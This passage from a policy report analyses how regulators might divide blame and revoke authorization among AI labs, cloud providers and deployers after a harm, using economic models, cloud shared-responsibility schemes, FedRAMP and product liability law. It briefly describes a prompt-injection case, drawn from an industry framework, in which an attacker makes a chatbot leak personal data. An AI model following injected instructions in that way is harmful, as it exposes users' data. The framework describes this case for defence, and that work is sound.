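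Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known causes. In one, a failure required two faulty steps. The method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect to those steps and almost none to a third step that was not at fault. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but a real product has many more parts that can interact.

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. In 1,000 trials, 5 failures give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 12 failures per 1,000, and 240 failures give one of about 215 to 267. Rare failures are much harder to trace. If the chatbot gives the fatal advice once in 10,000 conversations, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 replays will show no failure.

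Changes of wording that preserve meaning can also mislead the tester. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions and compared the effect with that of paraphrasing a sentence. The changed answers largely reflected the models' general sensitivity to wording. A tester should therefore reword the patient's messages and the firm's instructions without changing their meaning, and count the failures again. If rewording alone can raise the failures from 5 to 200, a rise to 240 is weak evidence that the content of the firm's instructions was responsible.

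The counts show what caused the failure, but applying the control rule also requires judging what each company could have known. A model that fails 290 times in 1,000 inside the finished product would almost certainly have failed at least once if the firm had tried twenty chest-pain conversations before launch. The laboratory's flaw does not excuse the firm for skipping that check. Likewise, if the laboratory knew that instructions like the firm's could switch off its model's caution, it should have warned its customers. How much each company spends on such checks depends partly on which of them expects to lose its authorization.

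### Who holds the records

The replay needs records from all three companies. The firm has the instructions in force that night, the documents the chatbot looked up and the booking system's replies. It should also have the full conversation, unless it deletes such logs to protect patients' privacy. The cloud company knows which version of the model it served, with what settings and filters, and what complaints it had received. The laboratory has the model and the results of its safety tests. Brown cites research identifying a saved snapshot of the system at the time of the harm as the most important accountability measure, and notes that this already happens with self-driving vehicles. If the laboratory has deleted that version of its model, the tester can only replay the conversation on a similar one.

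The control rule also gives each company a reason to keep poor records, since a company that wrote reckless instructions benefits if they disappear. A regulator could remove that advantage by assuming that any records a company had a duty to keep but can't produce would have counted against it.

Keeping more records also creates risks. These logs contain patients' medical complaints, and the firm's instructions may be its most valuable trade secret. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organizations about the records they keep, warns that companies can use records of other businesses for spying or to launch competing products. In 41 per cent of survey responses, the records included information about users, but only 9 per cent included information about other people affected by a system's outcomes. The clinic firm might reasonably refuse to show its logs to a cloud company that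 sells health software. An independent tester with no stake in the result would reduce that risk by seeing everything but publishing only the failure counts.

### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

If the firm has fine-tuned the model, the test should be run again on both the original model and the fine-tuned copy, with no instructions on either. Suppose the original fails 5 times in 1,000 and the copy 190 times. The extra training caused the fault, but several companies may have had a chance to prevent it. The firm chose the training conversations and could have repeated its chest-pain tests afterwards. If it used the cloud company's fine-tuning service, the cloud company could have offered a safety check. Williams and colleagues observe that upstream developers can't predict every modification. Under the control rule, the firm would answer for skipping its tests, and the laboratory for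 failing to warn customers about a danger it knew of. Under EU law, by contrast, anyone whose modifications to a model reach set thresholds takes on a developer's duties.

Open weights make part of the replay easier. A hosted model can give different answers to the same message even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider's computers process many customers' requests together. Shah observed that a model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed seed for its random choices, reproduces its answers exactly. The laboratory also can't withhold an open-weight model from the tester.

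But other evidence becomes scarcer. If the firm runs the model on its own machines, no cloud company keeps a second log, and the firm may have altered the weights. If the firm kept the model file, a digital fingerprint would show whether it still matches the laboratory's original. There may also be nobody receiving complaints from all the companies that use the model. If forty of them had the same fault, each might investigate its own incident and blame its own instructions.

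## How does the choice of target change what each company spends on safety?

A rule about who loses authorization after a harm also affects how much companies spend to prevent one. Each company in the AI stack weighs the cost of testing, filters and staff against what it stands to lose. Punishing the company at fault can still lead to too little spending on safety if another company could have prevented the harm more cheaply or if the punished company had little to lose.

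### The company that can prevent a harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued that the loss from an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test for courts. Under an older negligence test named after Judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. Under the newer test, the court asks only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for accidents even if it was not careless, and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking.

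Suppose that a mishandled emergency at a clinic causes $500,000 of harm, and that each firm selling a medical chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of causing one each year. A firm can reduce the chance to 3 per cent by spending $4,000 a year on checking how its chatbot handles chest pain. That prevents an expected $10,000 of harm, so the checks are worth buying. The laboratory that trained the model could achieve the same reduction for all its medical customers by spending $150,000 a year on extra training and tests. If it has only one medical customer, that customer is the cheapest cost avoider. If it has 41, their separate checks cost $164,000 in total, so the laboratory is the cheapest. The best target therefore depends on how many products share the fault, and a regulator looking at a single incident may not know that number.

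The test is less useful when two companies should both act, such as when the laboratory should warn its customers and the firm should test its product. If only the firm pays, the laboratory has no reason to send the warning. Splitting the loss can make things worse. If the laboratory, the cloud company and the firm each pay a third, the firm saves only about $3,300 by spending $4,000 on checks, so it skips them.

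A fault standard avoids this. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compares strict liability, under which an injurer pays for every accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because taking care eliminates the payment, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. By the same reasoning, if each of several companies pays only when it has skipped its own precautions, a careless company whose partners were careful pays the whole $500,000 itself.

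### Firms with too little to lose

All this assumes that the companies can pay. Shavell mainly studies judgment-proof firms, which are too poor to pay for the harm they may cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has. Under strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and those with somewhat more take some care but too little.

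If the clinic firm has $100,000 in the bank, the checks reduce its chance of losing that money by two percentage points, which is worth $2,000. The checks cost $4,000, so the firm will not buy them, even though they would spare patients an expected $10,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, the same checks would remove the entire 5 per cent chance of losing $100,000. That is worth $5,000, so the firm buys them. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, firms begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause. But in this example, a firm with less than $80,000 would skip the checks under either rule.

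Insurance could fill the gap, but poor firms have little reason to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise have left to the victim. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers making insurance or a minimum level of assets a condition of doing business. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful otherwise. An insurer could easily check whether the clinic firm had run its chest-pain tests, but would find it harder to judge how seriously the engineers took the results. Both requirements can also shut out small firms whose products would have been worth having.

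### What a lost authorization costs

Revocation gets around part of this problem because it takes away future profit, which a firm with no savings may still have. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution when:

cost of care < (chance of revocation without care − chance with care) × value of the authorization

The authorization is worth the profit that the company would lose without it, even if it made the best of its remaining options. Those options greatly affect this value for a small firm.

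If a regulator would bar the clinic firm from selling medical chatbots after a mishandled emergency, the firm could lose $2 million, or $400,000 of profit a year for five years. The checks reduce the chance of that loss by two percentage points, which is worth $40,000, ten times what they cost. If the laboratory would only close the firm's account, the firm could move to a rival's model in two weeks. It would lose about $15,000 of profit and might spend $10,000 adapting its instructions. The same checks would then save it only $500 on average, less than they cost, so it would skip them. FoloToy was in much the same position when OpenAI suspended it.

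Even a regulator's ban may not deter a start-up with few staff, little equipment and no reputation. Its owners could close it and open another company, unless the regulator keeps track of who they are. A failing firm is also hard to deter. With less than six months left in business, the clinic firm would have under $200,000 to lose, too little to justify spending $4,000 on checks.

A large developer has the opposite problem. Say the laboratory makes $20,000 a year in profit from each of its 41 medical customers, or $100,000 from each over five years. If only the customer loses its authorization after an incident, the laboratory loses that $100,000. Its extra training would reduce the chance of this loss by two percentage points, which is worth $2,000 per customer, or $82,000 in total. That is well below the training's $150,000 cost, even though the training would prevent an expected $410,000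 of harm a year. The $82,000 is also an overestimate, because some clinics would switch to another chatbot built on the same model.

A regulator could threaten the laboratory directly, but a crude threat would give it a reason to stop selling to clinics rather than pay for the extra training. Suppose the laboratory earns $1 billion a year from the model and would lose the right to offer it to anyone after a single mishandled emergency. If the 41 firms' incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 88 per cent without the extra training and still 71 per cent with it. The laboratory's cheapest protection is to give up its sales to clinics, which costs it only $820,000 a year. Some suppliers of raw materials for medical implants responded to lawsuits in much the same way.

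A fault standard also helps here. If the laboratory loses its authorization only when it has skipped reasonable training and tests, it can spend the $150,000 and keep its medical customers. The regulator could then threaten a much smaller penalty, the loss of only the right to serve medical customers. That would cost the laboratory $4.1 million over five years, so an 88 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of about $3.6 million. The laboratory is also more likely to believe this threat, since it may doubt that a regulator would withdraw a model on which many other users depend.

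In theory, the companies could undo the regulator's choice of target by contract. A firm that faces fines for a model's faults can demand a lower price or a promise that the laboratory will reimburse it. This works if everyone can pay and the firm has enough bargaining power. It works less well for suspensions, because a contract can't transfer a suspension to the laboratory. The laboratory could promise to cover the firm's lost profits, but a customer worth $20,000 a year is unlikely to get that promise.

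### When every layer loses

The calculations so far assume that a regulator can tell which company took care. If it can't, it may be tempted to withdraw authorization from every layer. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies a similar problem in teams whose members can see only their joint result, not one another's effort. It shows that members free-ride on one another when the team shares out everything it earns.

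In a simple example, two companies jointly supply safety. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which they split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it supplies. Their combined profit is highest when each supplies 0.5, because beyond that point extra safety costs more than it brings in. But each company receives only half of the revenue from the safety it supplies, so each stops at 0.25.

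No other division of the revenue solves this. Border (2004) explains the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Each member would work hard enough only if it received the full value of its last bit of effort, but the team can pay out that value only once. If the team is willing to discard revenue, it can solve the problem by paying each member a fixed amount when the joint result reaches the target and paying nobody when it falls short. In the example, each company gets 0.5 if total safety reaches 1. A company that expects its partner to supply 0.5 will also supply 0.5, at a cost of 0.25, because otherwise it gets nothing.

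A rule that takes authorization from every layer after a harm has the same form. In Border's version, the result depends only on effort, so nobody loses anything if everyone does enough, but AI products can cause harm even when every company has been careful. A cloud company with 1,000 careful medical customers, each with a 3 per cent chance of an incident a year, would face about 30 incidents annually, any one of which could shut it down. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk.

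The threat can also fail because the companies distrust each other. If the firm expects the laboratory to do nothing, it would have to pay 1 to supply the whole unit of safety alone and would receive only 0.5, so it does nothing either and both companies lose.

The worst effect of withdrawing authorization from every layer is probably secrecy. If only the company at fault loses its authorization, a laboratory that discovers a customer's reckless instructions can protect itself by reporting them. If every layer loses authorization, the laboratory would lose its own by making the same report, so all three companies gain by keeping quiet. Rasmusen describes a "massacre" contract that punishes every member except one when the result is poor. A regulator could adapt the idea by sparing the first company to report an incident, much as competition authorities treat the first cartel member to confess,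 though this could reward a careless company for reporting quickly.

Collective punishment makes most sense when nobody can discover who failed. If a replay test can find the cause, a regulator has less reason to accept the drawbacks of collective punishment.

### A model with two layers

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply similar economics to AI, but they study minimum safety standards instead of punishment after a harm. Their model has one developer and one deployer, which act in this order:

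1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both. The deployer is responsible for the floor on the finished product.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build into the model, or stays out.
4. The deployer decides how much safety to add, or stays out. If either company stays out, both earn nothing.
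5. The product earns revenue, and the companies share it.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to safety. Let x be the safety of the developer's model and y the safety of the finished product. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, the revenue per unit of safety is r, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for the developer and the deployer. Their profits are:

- developer: δry − c₀x²
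- deployer: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

The deployer moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. Without a floor, it adds (1 − δ)r / 2c₁ of safety, regardless of what the developer has done. Beyond that amount, more safety would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. If the floor requires more, the deployer adds just enough to reach it, or leaves the market if doing so would lose it money.

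The developer can predict this response and picks whichever of two options earns it more. It can supply δr / 2c₀, its best choice when there is no floor, or the smallest amount that meets its own floor and keeps the deployer willing to stay.

### How a weak floor can reduce safety

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, they face the same choice as the two companies in the example for Holmstrom's result. With no rule, each supplies 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50. Each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

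Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the deployer alone. The product is already safer than that, but the floor gives the developer a reason to contribute nothing. Without the floor, doing so would reduce the product's safety to 0.25 and halve the developer's revenue. With it, the deployer has to make up the difference, so the developer cuts its contribution to 0, saving 0.0625 in costs and losing only 0.005 in revenue. Its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer spends 0.49² = 0.2401 and earns 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. Final safety falls to 0.49.

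Other floors give very different results under the same formulas:

| Floor | Developer's part | Deployer's part | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
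| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but weaker floors do more damage. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 on the deployer alone makes the product less safe, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. The risk is smaller if the developer receives less of the revenue. If it receives a fifth, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 reduce safety. Model access may well be a small part of what a clinic pays for a chatbot, so the effect there could be modest.

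A strict floor on the deployer alone makes the product safe because, as with Holmstrom's collective threat, neither company earns anything unless the product's safety reaches 1. But the developer moves first and can leave so much of the work to the deployer that the deployer makes no profit, and a small firm in that position could not survive a bad month. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer keeps final safety at 1 and divides the work equally, and both companies earn more than they did with no rule.

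Although both companies gain, they don't simply agree to do this themselves because the deployer acts last. Once the developer has supplied 0.5, the deployer earns more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise to add 0.5. The developer foresees this, so it supplies less too. Economists would call the two floors a commitment device because they make both promises believable.

Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects can occur with other numbers. In the one-quality version, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some floor on the deployer, set below the unregulated level, reduces safety. Some pair of floors, slightly above what the two companies would have done anyway, also increases both companies' profits. A June 2025 revision extends both results to products that differ in performance as well as safety, provided that improving one does not make the other too expensive.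 Laufer and colleagues also find that a floor on the developer alone does not backfire.

In the first version's own proof for the floor of 0.49, unlike in the example above, the companies negotiate their shares after hearing the rule. They choose the split that maximizes their total profit, which gives the developer 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88 per cent. The developer then supplies 0.245, almost as much as before, and final safety is again 0.49. The weak floor therefore barely changes who does the safety work here, but it shifts revenue to the developer and leaves the deployer with no profit.

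### What the model leaves out

In this model, no one is injured, safety is a known quantity that customers pay for, and the regulator sees exactly how much of it each company has supplied. The makers of a real chatbot may not discover a dangerous fault until a patient uses it. A real regulator could also test the finished chatbot much more easily than it could check how hard a laboratory had tried to make it safe, so the floor on the deployer would be easier to enforce than the floor on the laboratory, which is the one that prevents the backfiring.

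The model has no rival developers either. A deployer left with a profit of 0.0049 would normally look for another supplier, which might stop the laboratory from cutting back so far. The deployer also cannot make the AI less safe, although fine-tuning sometimes does. Most importantly for the choice of sanction, the regulator acts before anyone sells the product, so the model is closer to certification than to suspension after a harm, when a company could lose its authorization despite having met every standard.

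Laufer accepts some of these limits. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he writes that the model, since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. He compares the problem to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their checks.

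### Would deployers fill the gap anyway?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) replies directly to Laufer and colleagues and finds that competition changes the result. In the paper's setup, one developer supplies several firms. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety to add before competing with each other for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. The developer pays nothing for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

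In this model, a weak floor on the deployers changes nothing, and a strict one increases total safety without reducing the developer's part. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. Judging by the formulas, the costs seem to matter most. Laufer and colleagues' deployer adds the same amount of safety however good or bad the AI model is, so it fills a gap only if a floor forces it to. Tsoy's deployers aim for a particular level of safety and make up whatever the developer leaves undone, even without a floor. The developer can therefore already cut back and rely on them, so a weak floor gives it no new opportunity to do so.

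The same difference matters for rules on developers. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.75. In Tsoy's model, a modest requirement on the developer may add nothing, because the firms reduce their own spending to match. The products become safer only if the requirement exceeds the firms' target.

Which paper fits better depends on how deployers behave. A clinic firm that keeps testing until its chatbot fails fewer than five times in 1,000 trials resembles Tsoy's firms. A firm that spends its usual $4,000 on tests, whichever AI model it has bought, resembles the deployer in the earlier paper. Both papers are theoretical, but a regulator could get some evidence by comparing what deployers spend on testing before and after a developer releases a safer model. FoloToy's case is weak evidence for the earlier paper, since the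 company tightened its safeguards only after OpenAI suspended it.

Tsoy still finds a reason to put some pressure on developers. Better training by the developer helps every firm that uses the model, so the benefit grows with the number of customers. The firms would sometimes be willing to pay for more of it together, but each negotiates its own fee, and the developer receives only part of what its work is worth to them. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidize this work and recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. The analysis assumes similar firms and perfect enforcement, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also warns that very strict rules reduce profits, so firms may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

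## What does cloud computing's division of responsibility teach?

Cloud companies have divided security work with their customers for more than a decade. A business that rents computers from Amazon can lose data because Amazon failed to secure a building or because the business chose a weak password, so both need to know in advance which tasks are theirs. The industry calls this division the "shared responsibility model", and several published schemes for AI build on it.

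### Who secures what

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets many customers share one machine. The customer protects its own data, chooses its settings and decides who may log in.

The line between them moves with the type of service. A customer that rents a bare server from AWS must update the operating system and set up the firewall itself, whereas AWS looks after the operating system of its storage service. Google Cloud also takes over more of the work as customers move from rented servers to finished software. In simplified form, the usual division is:

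| Task | Rented server | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the application | Customer | Both | Provider |
| Deciding who gets access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Protecting and classifying data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

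Security specialists call each safeguard a control. Inherited controls are those the supplier runs on the customer's behalf, such as the physical protection of a data centre. Customers can also use them as evidence in an audit. For example, Google Cloud lets customers cite its default encryption when an auditor asks how they protect their data. This saves a lot of repeated work, since a twelve-person firm could hardly audit a data centre itself, and one good audit can serve every firm that rents space there.

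### The versions for AI

Microsoft takes responsibility for the infrastructure, model hosting and platform safeguards. It leaves customers to protect sensitive data, comply with regulations and defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI projects into five scopes by how much of the system the customer owns. The clinic chatbot falls into the third, which covers companies that build their own application on someone else's model. If the firm fine-tuned the model, the chatbot would move to the fourth. In both scopes, AWS tells customers to work out how their product could be attacked or go wrong.

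The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco, has made the most detailed attempt to divide responsibility across the whole AI stack. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and aims to name exactly one accountable party for each component. In its main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud company is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application's builder is accountable for the filters and access limits that should have stopped the leak, and the organization using the chatbot is accountable for deciding what data the chatbot could reach.

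An incident can therefore have four accountable parties even when each component has only one. CoSAI accepts this because it wants investigators to ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each one. That is a sensible way to organize repairs, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to suspend one company or all four.

Some of CoSAI's assignments are also debatable. It makes the model developer accountable for fine-tuning, even though it expects the application's builder to do the work. If the clinic firm trained the model on old conversations with receptionists, the laboratory would answer for training data it might never have seen. Under the control rule, the firm would answer for choosing that data.

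None of these schemes imposes a sanction. CoSAI states that it does not define consequences for failures and leaves them to regulation, contracts and company policy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) that its AI Controls Matrix divides 247 objectives among five roles. Even with responsibilities divided this finely, no one can lose an account or a licence unless a contract or a law provides for it.

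### How FedRAMP withdraws approval

FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for the cloud services it buys. A cloud company usually hires an independent assessor and then applies for a certification. Federal agencies share the resulting evidence, but FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* leaves each agency to decide whether to keep using the service.

Approval depends on continued monitoring. New rules took effect in July 2026, though many don't become mandatory for existing services until January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that providers must file quarterly reports and notify customers of significant changes.

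The penalties in FedRAMP (2026) depend on the failure. A provider that ignores an urgent message may get anything from a negative rating in the government's online marketplace to a suspension. One that lacks proper procedures for reporting incidents must submit a corrective action plan and has three months to carry it out, after which FedRAMP can revoke its authorization. While a plan is in force, FedRAMP can require the provider to seek approval before making significant changes. Assessors can lose their recognition too, and the loss is permanent if FedRAMP revokes it twice. This gives them a reason not to pass a paying client too easily.

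In July 2026, FedRAMP threatened to revoke certifications over a small failure. It sent a test message to every certified service, and 652 responded while 10 did not. The ten included products from Accenture Federal Services and Forcepoint. FedRAMP sent several more emails and asked the agencies using the services for help, then published the ten names on 22 July. It gave the providers until 4 August to submit a plan. Services without one would lose certification the next day.

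Nobody had accused these services of leaking data. But FedRAMP created the rule after messages about a government emergency order failed to reach providers in 2025, and a supplier can't act on a warning it doesn't receive. The test is also easy to run and leaves little room for argument about who failed.

A more gradual procedure appears in FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, a proposal for services certified under the older rules. It covers providers that fail to share security data or hold a monthly meeting with their government customers. The proposed steps are:

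1. After the first failure, FedRAMP asks for a corrective plan, tells all agencies and allows a month to carry it out.
2. After the second, it asks for an updated plan and tells agencies again.
3. After the third, it publishes a summary of the failures and marks the service as in remediation.
4. After the fourth, it warns agencies that revocation is pending.
5. After the fifth, it revokes the certification and removes the service from the marketplace for at least six months.

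To clear its record, the provider must go twelve months without a failure. A service removed at the last step would need a full new assessment to return. The gradual steps give agencies time to prepare, but they would work poorly for a dangerous chatbot, because a provider could fail its duties for several months with no consequence except harm to its reputation.

### When the platform underneath loses approval

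Suppose the clinic firm sells its chatbot to a federal hospital and relies on a certified cloud platform. If the platform loses its certification, the chatbot does not seem to lose its own automatically. FedRAMP's enforcement rules treat each service separately and do not make one revocation trigger another. According to *What's New with the FedRAMP Marketplace*, the marketplace also lists the certified and uncertified resources that each service uses, so a certified service can evidently rely on an uncertified supplier.

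The firm would still have a problem, because much of its evidence came from the platform. It would probably have to find another way to show that the data centre and encryption were secure, or move to another platform and report a significant change. Meanwhile, each agency could decide the risk was too high and stop using the chatbot. Inheritance therefore passes a supplier's problems to its customers even when no regulator has punished those customers.

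How much warning customers get depends on whether the provider cancels its own certification or has it revoked. FedRAMP says a provider should give 120 days' notice before cancelling, and warns of severe consequences for agencies that use the service. In July, public notice came only 14 days before the planned revocations. A small firm might manage to move a chatbot in four months but would struggle to do it in two weeks.

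### Capital One and Snowflake

FedRAMP covers government purchases. Two breaches at private companies show who paid when a customer's part of the security failed.

In 2019 a former Amazon employee stole data on about 106 million people from servers that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. She made a badly configured firewall request temporary login credentials from an internal AWS service. Those credentials gave access to far more of the bank's storage than the firewall needed. Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One, as the customer, was responsible for configuring the firewall and limiting its permissions.

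In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud, and ordered it to improve its controls. Capital One later agreed to settle a lawsuit by its customers for $190 million. Together, the two sums come to about $2.50 for each person affected. No regulator fined Amazon, but this is weak evidence that Amazon was blameless, because the Comptroller mainly supervises banks.

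The second case involved Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter its customers' accounts. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, told roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020 and still worked, and the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. One customer, AT&T, lost call and text records covering nearly all its mobile subscribers and agreed to pay $28 million to settle their claims over that breach.

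Snowflake faced lawsuits too, but by the end of 2024 no regulator had announced a fine against it. The company changed its product anyway. In July 2024 it began letting administrators require the second login step for all their users, and from October it required that step by default for people using passwords to log in to new accounts.

### Were there cheaper fixes upstream?

Snowflake could almost certainly have protected more customers by making a second login step the default. Customers could have protected themselves, but each had to notice the risk and persuade its staff to act. A default also protects customers who never think about the risk. The second step takes users extra time, and automated programs that log in with a password need a different arrangement. Even so, Snowflake was able to introduce the default within months of the attacks, which suggests that it could have done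 so earlier.

The evidence on Capital One is more mixed, because the attack needed a weakness on each side. The bank's firewall passed on the attacker's request, and AWS's internal service answered it without further checks. In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had protected its cloud against this type of attack since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS released a more secure version of the service that November, but let customers decide whether to require it. Forcing the switch could have broken older software. The new version also would not have corrected the bank's excessive permissions, so a more determined attacker might have found another way in.

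These cases fit the theory of the cheapest cost avoider, since the platform could protect thousands of customers with one change but had little reason to make it while customers paid for each breach. Publicity and lawsuits eventually gave Snowflake a reason to act, much as PIRG's report did for FoloToy. The cases do not prove, however, that blaming customers led AWS or Snowflake to neglect security.

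Google Cloud itself criticizes the shared responsibility model, writing that it "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security and that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. The report it cites ranks misconfiguration third among threats, which is too weak to support the claim about breaches. Google offers "shared fate" instead, with secure default settings, ready-made designs and access to insurance from outside companies. The defaults are an improvement, but the name "shared fate" is an overstatement, because Google describes no duty to pay part of a customer's loss or give up any business after a breach. Some of the help also consists of products Google sells.

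### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An inspector can read a cloud customer's settings to see whether the second login step is compulsory and whether a storage folder is public. The clinic chatbot has no setting that shows whether it handles chest pain safely, so someone has to send it many messages and count the failures, as in the replay test for tracing a fault to its layer.

The count may also be out of date within weeks. If the laboratory updates the model, the same instructions can produce different answers even though the firm has changed nothing. Cloud software changes too, but an update that made private folders public without notice would be an obvious defect. It is much harder to spot that a new model is better at most tasks but slightly worse at recognizing emergencies, so retesting after a change matters a great deal for AI.

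The largest difference is that customers inherit a model's safety less reliably than a data centre's security. A locked data centre protects every tenant in roughly the same way, so customers can rely on one inspection, but a model's caution depends on what the customer and the patient add. In the replay example, one firm inherited a safe model and made it unsafe with its own instructions. Patients' input matters too. Microsoft acknowledges that user input strongly influences what generative AI produces, and no table can assign that influence to a single supplier.

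AWS also notes that traditional databases can restrict each user to particular records, but a general-purpose model has no such controls over the information inside it or the text it receives. Before data reaches the model, the customer must therefore filter out whatever the user isn't allowed to see. Assigning the customer this task in a table of responsibilities doesn't enable the model to enforce the limit.

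Cloud computing is less tidy than this contrast suggests, however. Capital One's breach also resulted from choices on both sides, and it took an attack to reveal the danger. The industry still found the division of tasks useful, even though it did not settle who could best have prevented the harm.

### What a responsibility table can still do

The same is true of AI, because many of the tasks that make a product safer are easy to check even when its behaviour is not. CoSAI expects developers to document each new version of a model and disclose known weaknesses, and platform providers to report incidents and let customers control how long logs are kept. For the most independent AI agents, it asks for a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment. An inspector can check whether a record of each task exists.

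For the clinic chatbot, a regulator might require the laboratory to announce model updates in advance, the cloud company to keep its logs for a year, and the firm to repeat its chest-pain tests before switching to a new version. If the firm skipped the tests, the regulator could suspend it without first proving that the laboratory's model was sound. FedRAMP's email test works the same way. Requiring platform providers to vet their customers would also help, since CoSAI's list of their duties leaves this out. When PIRG's invented toymaker approached AI companies, most asked it almost nothing.

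The duties should include some that only the supplier can easily perform, or the table will have the same weakness that Snowflake's customers discovered. For example, a cloud company could turn on logging by default and let medical customers keep the old version of a model while they test the new one. The finished product would still need testing, because the firm could keep perfect logs of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, such as telling patients with chest pain to delay care.

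## What does product liability make each layer pay for?

The responsibility tables that cloud companies publish don't provide compensation for injured patients. A patient who was hospitalized after a clinic chatbot told them to wait until Monday for care would probably turn to product liability, the law that makes companies compensate people injured by their defective products. Modern product liability is mostly strict, so the patient would generally need to show only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

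Courts that apply product liability law award money and seldom take away a company's authorization. But judges have spent decades deciding how much of the blame belongs to the supplier of a part when a finished product causes harm, and the sums at stake affect how much each company spends on preventing accidents.

### Chatbots under the EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The old law still covers earlier products. Under the new directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the patient's phone or on a distant server. Under its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), companies that provide AI systems are manufacturers.

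The same preamble excludes "information", such as the contents of an e-book. The clinic firm might therefore argue that bad information harmed the patient. That argument looks weak, because the patient's complaint is about the program that produced the reply, and the preamble lists AI systems among the software that can cause damage when it runs. Courts will still have to decide what counts as information.

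A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A notice saying "this chatbot does not give medical advice" would not by itself protect the firm from liability, since warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts also take account of recalls and other safety interventions, though these create no presumption of a defect. A suspension could therefore help a patient who sues later, which gives companies some reason to avoid withdrawing a product voluntarily.

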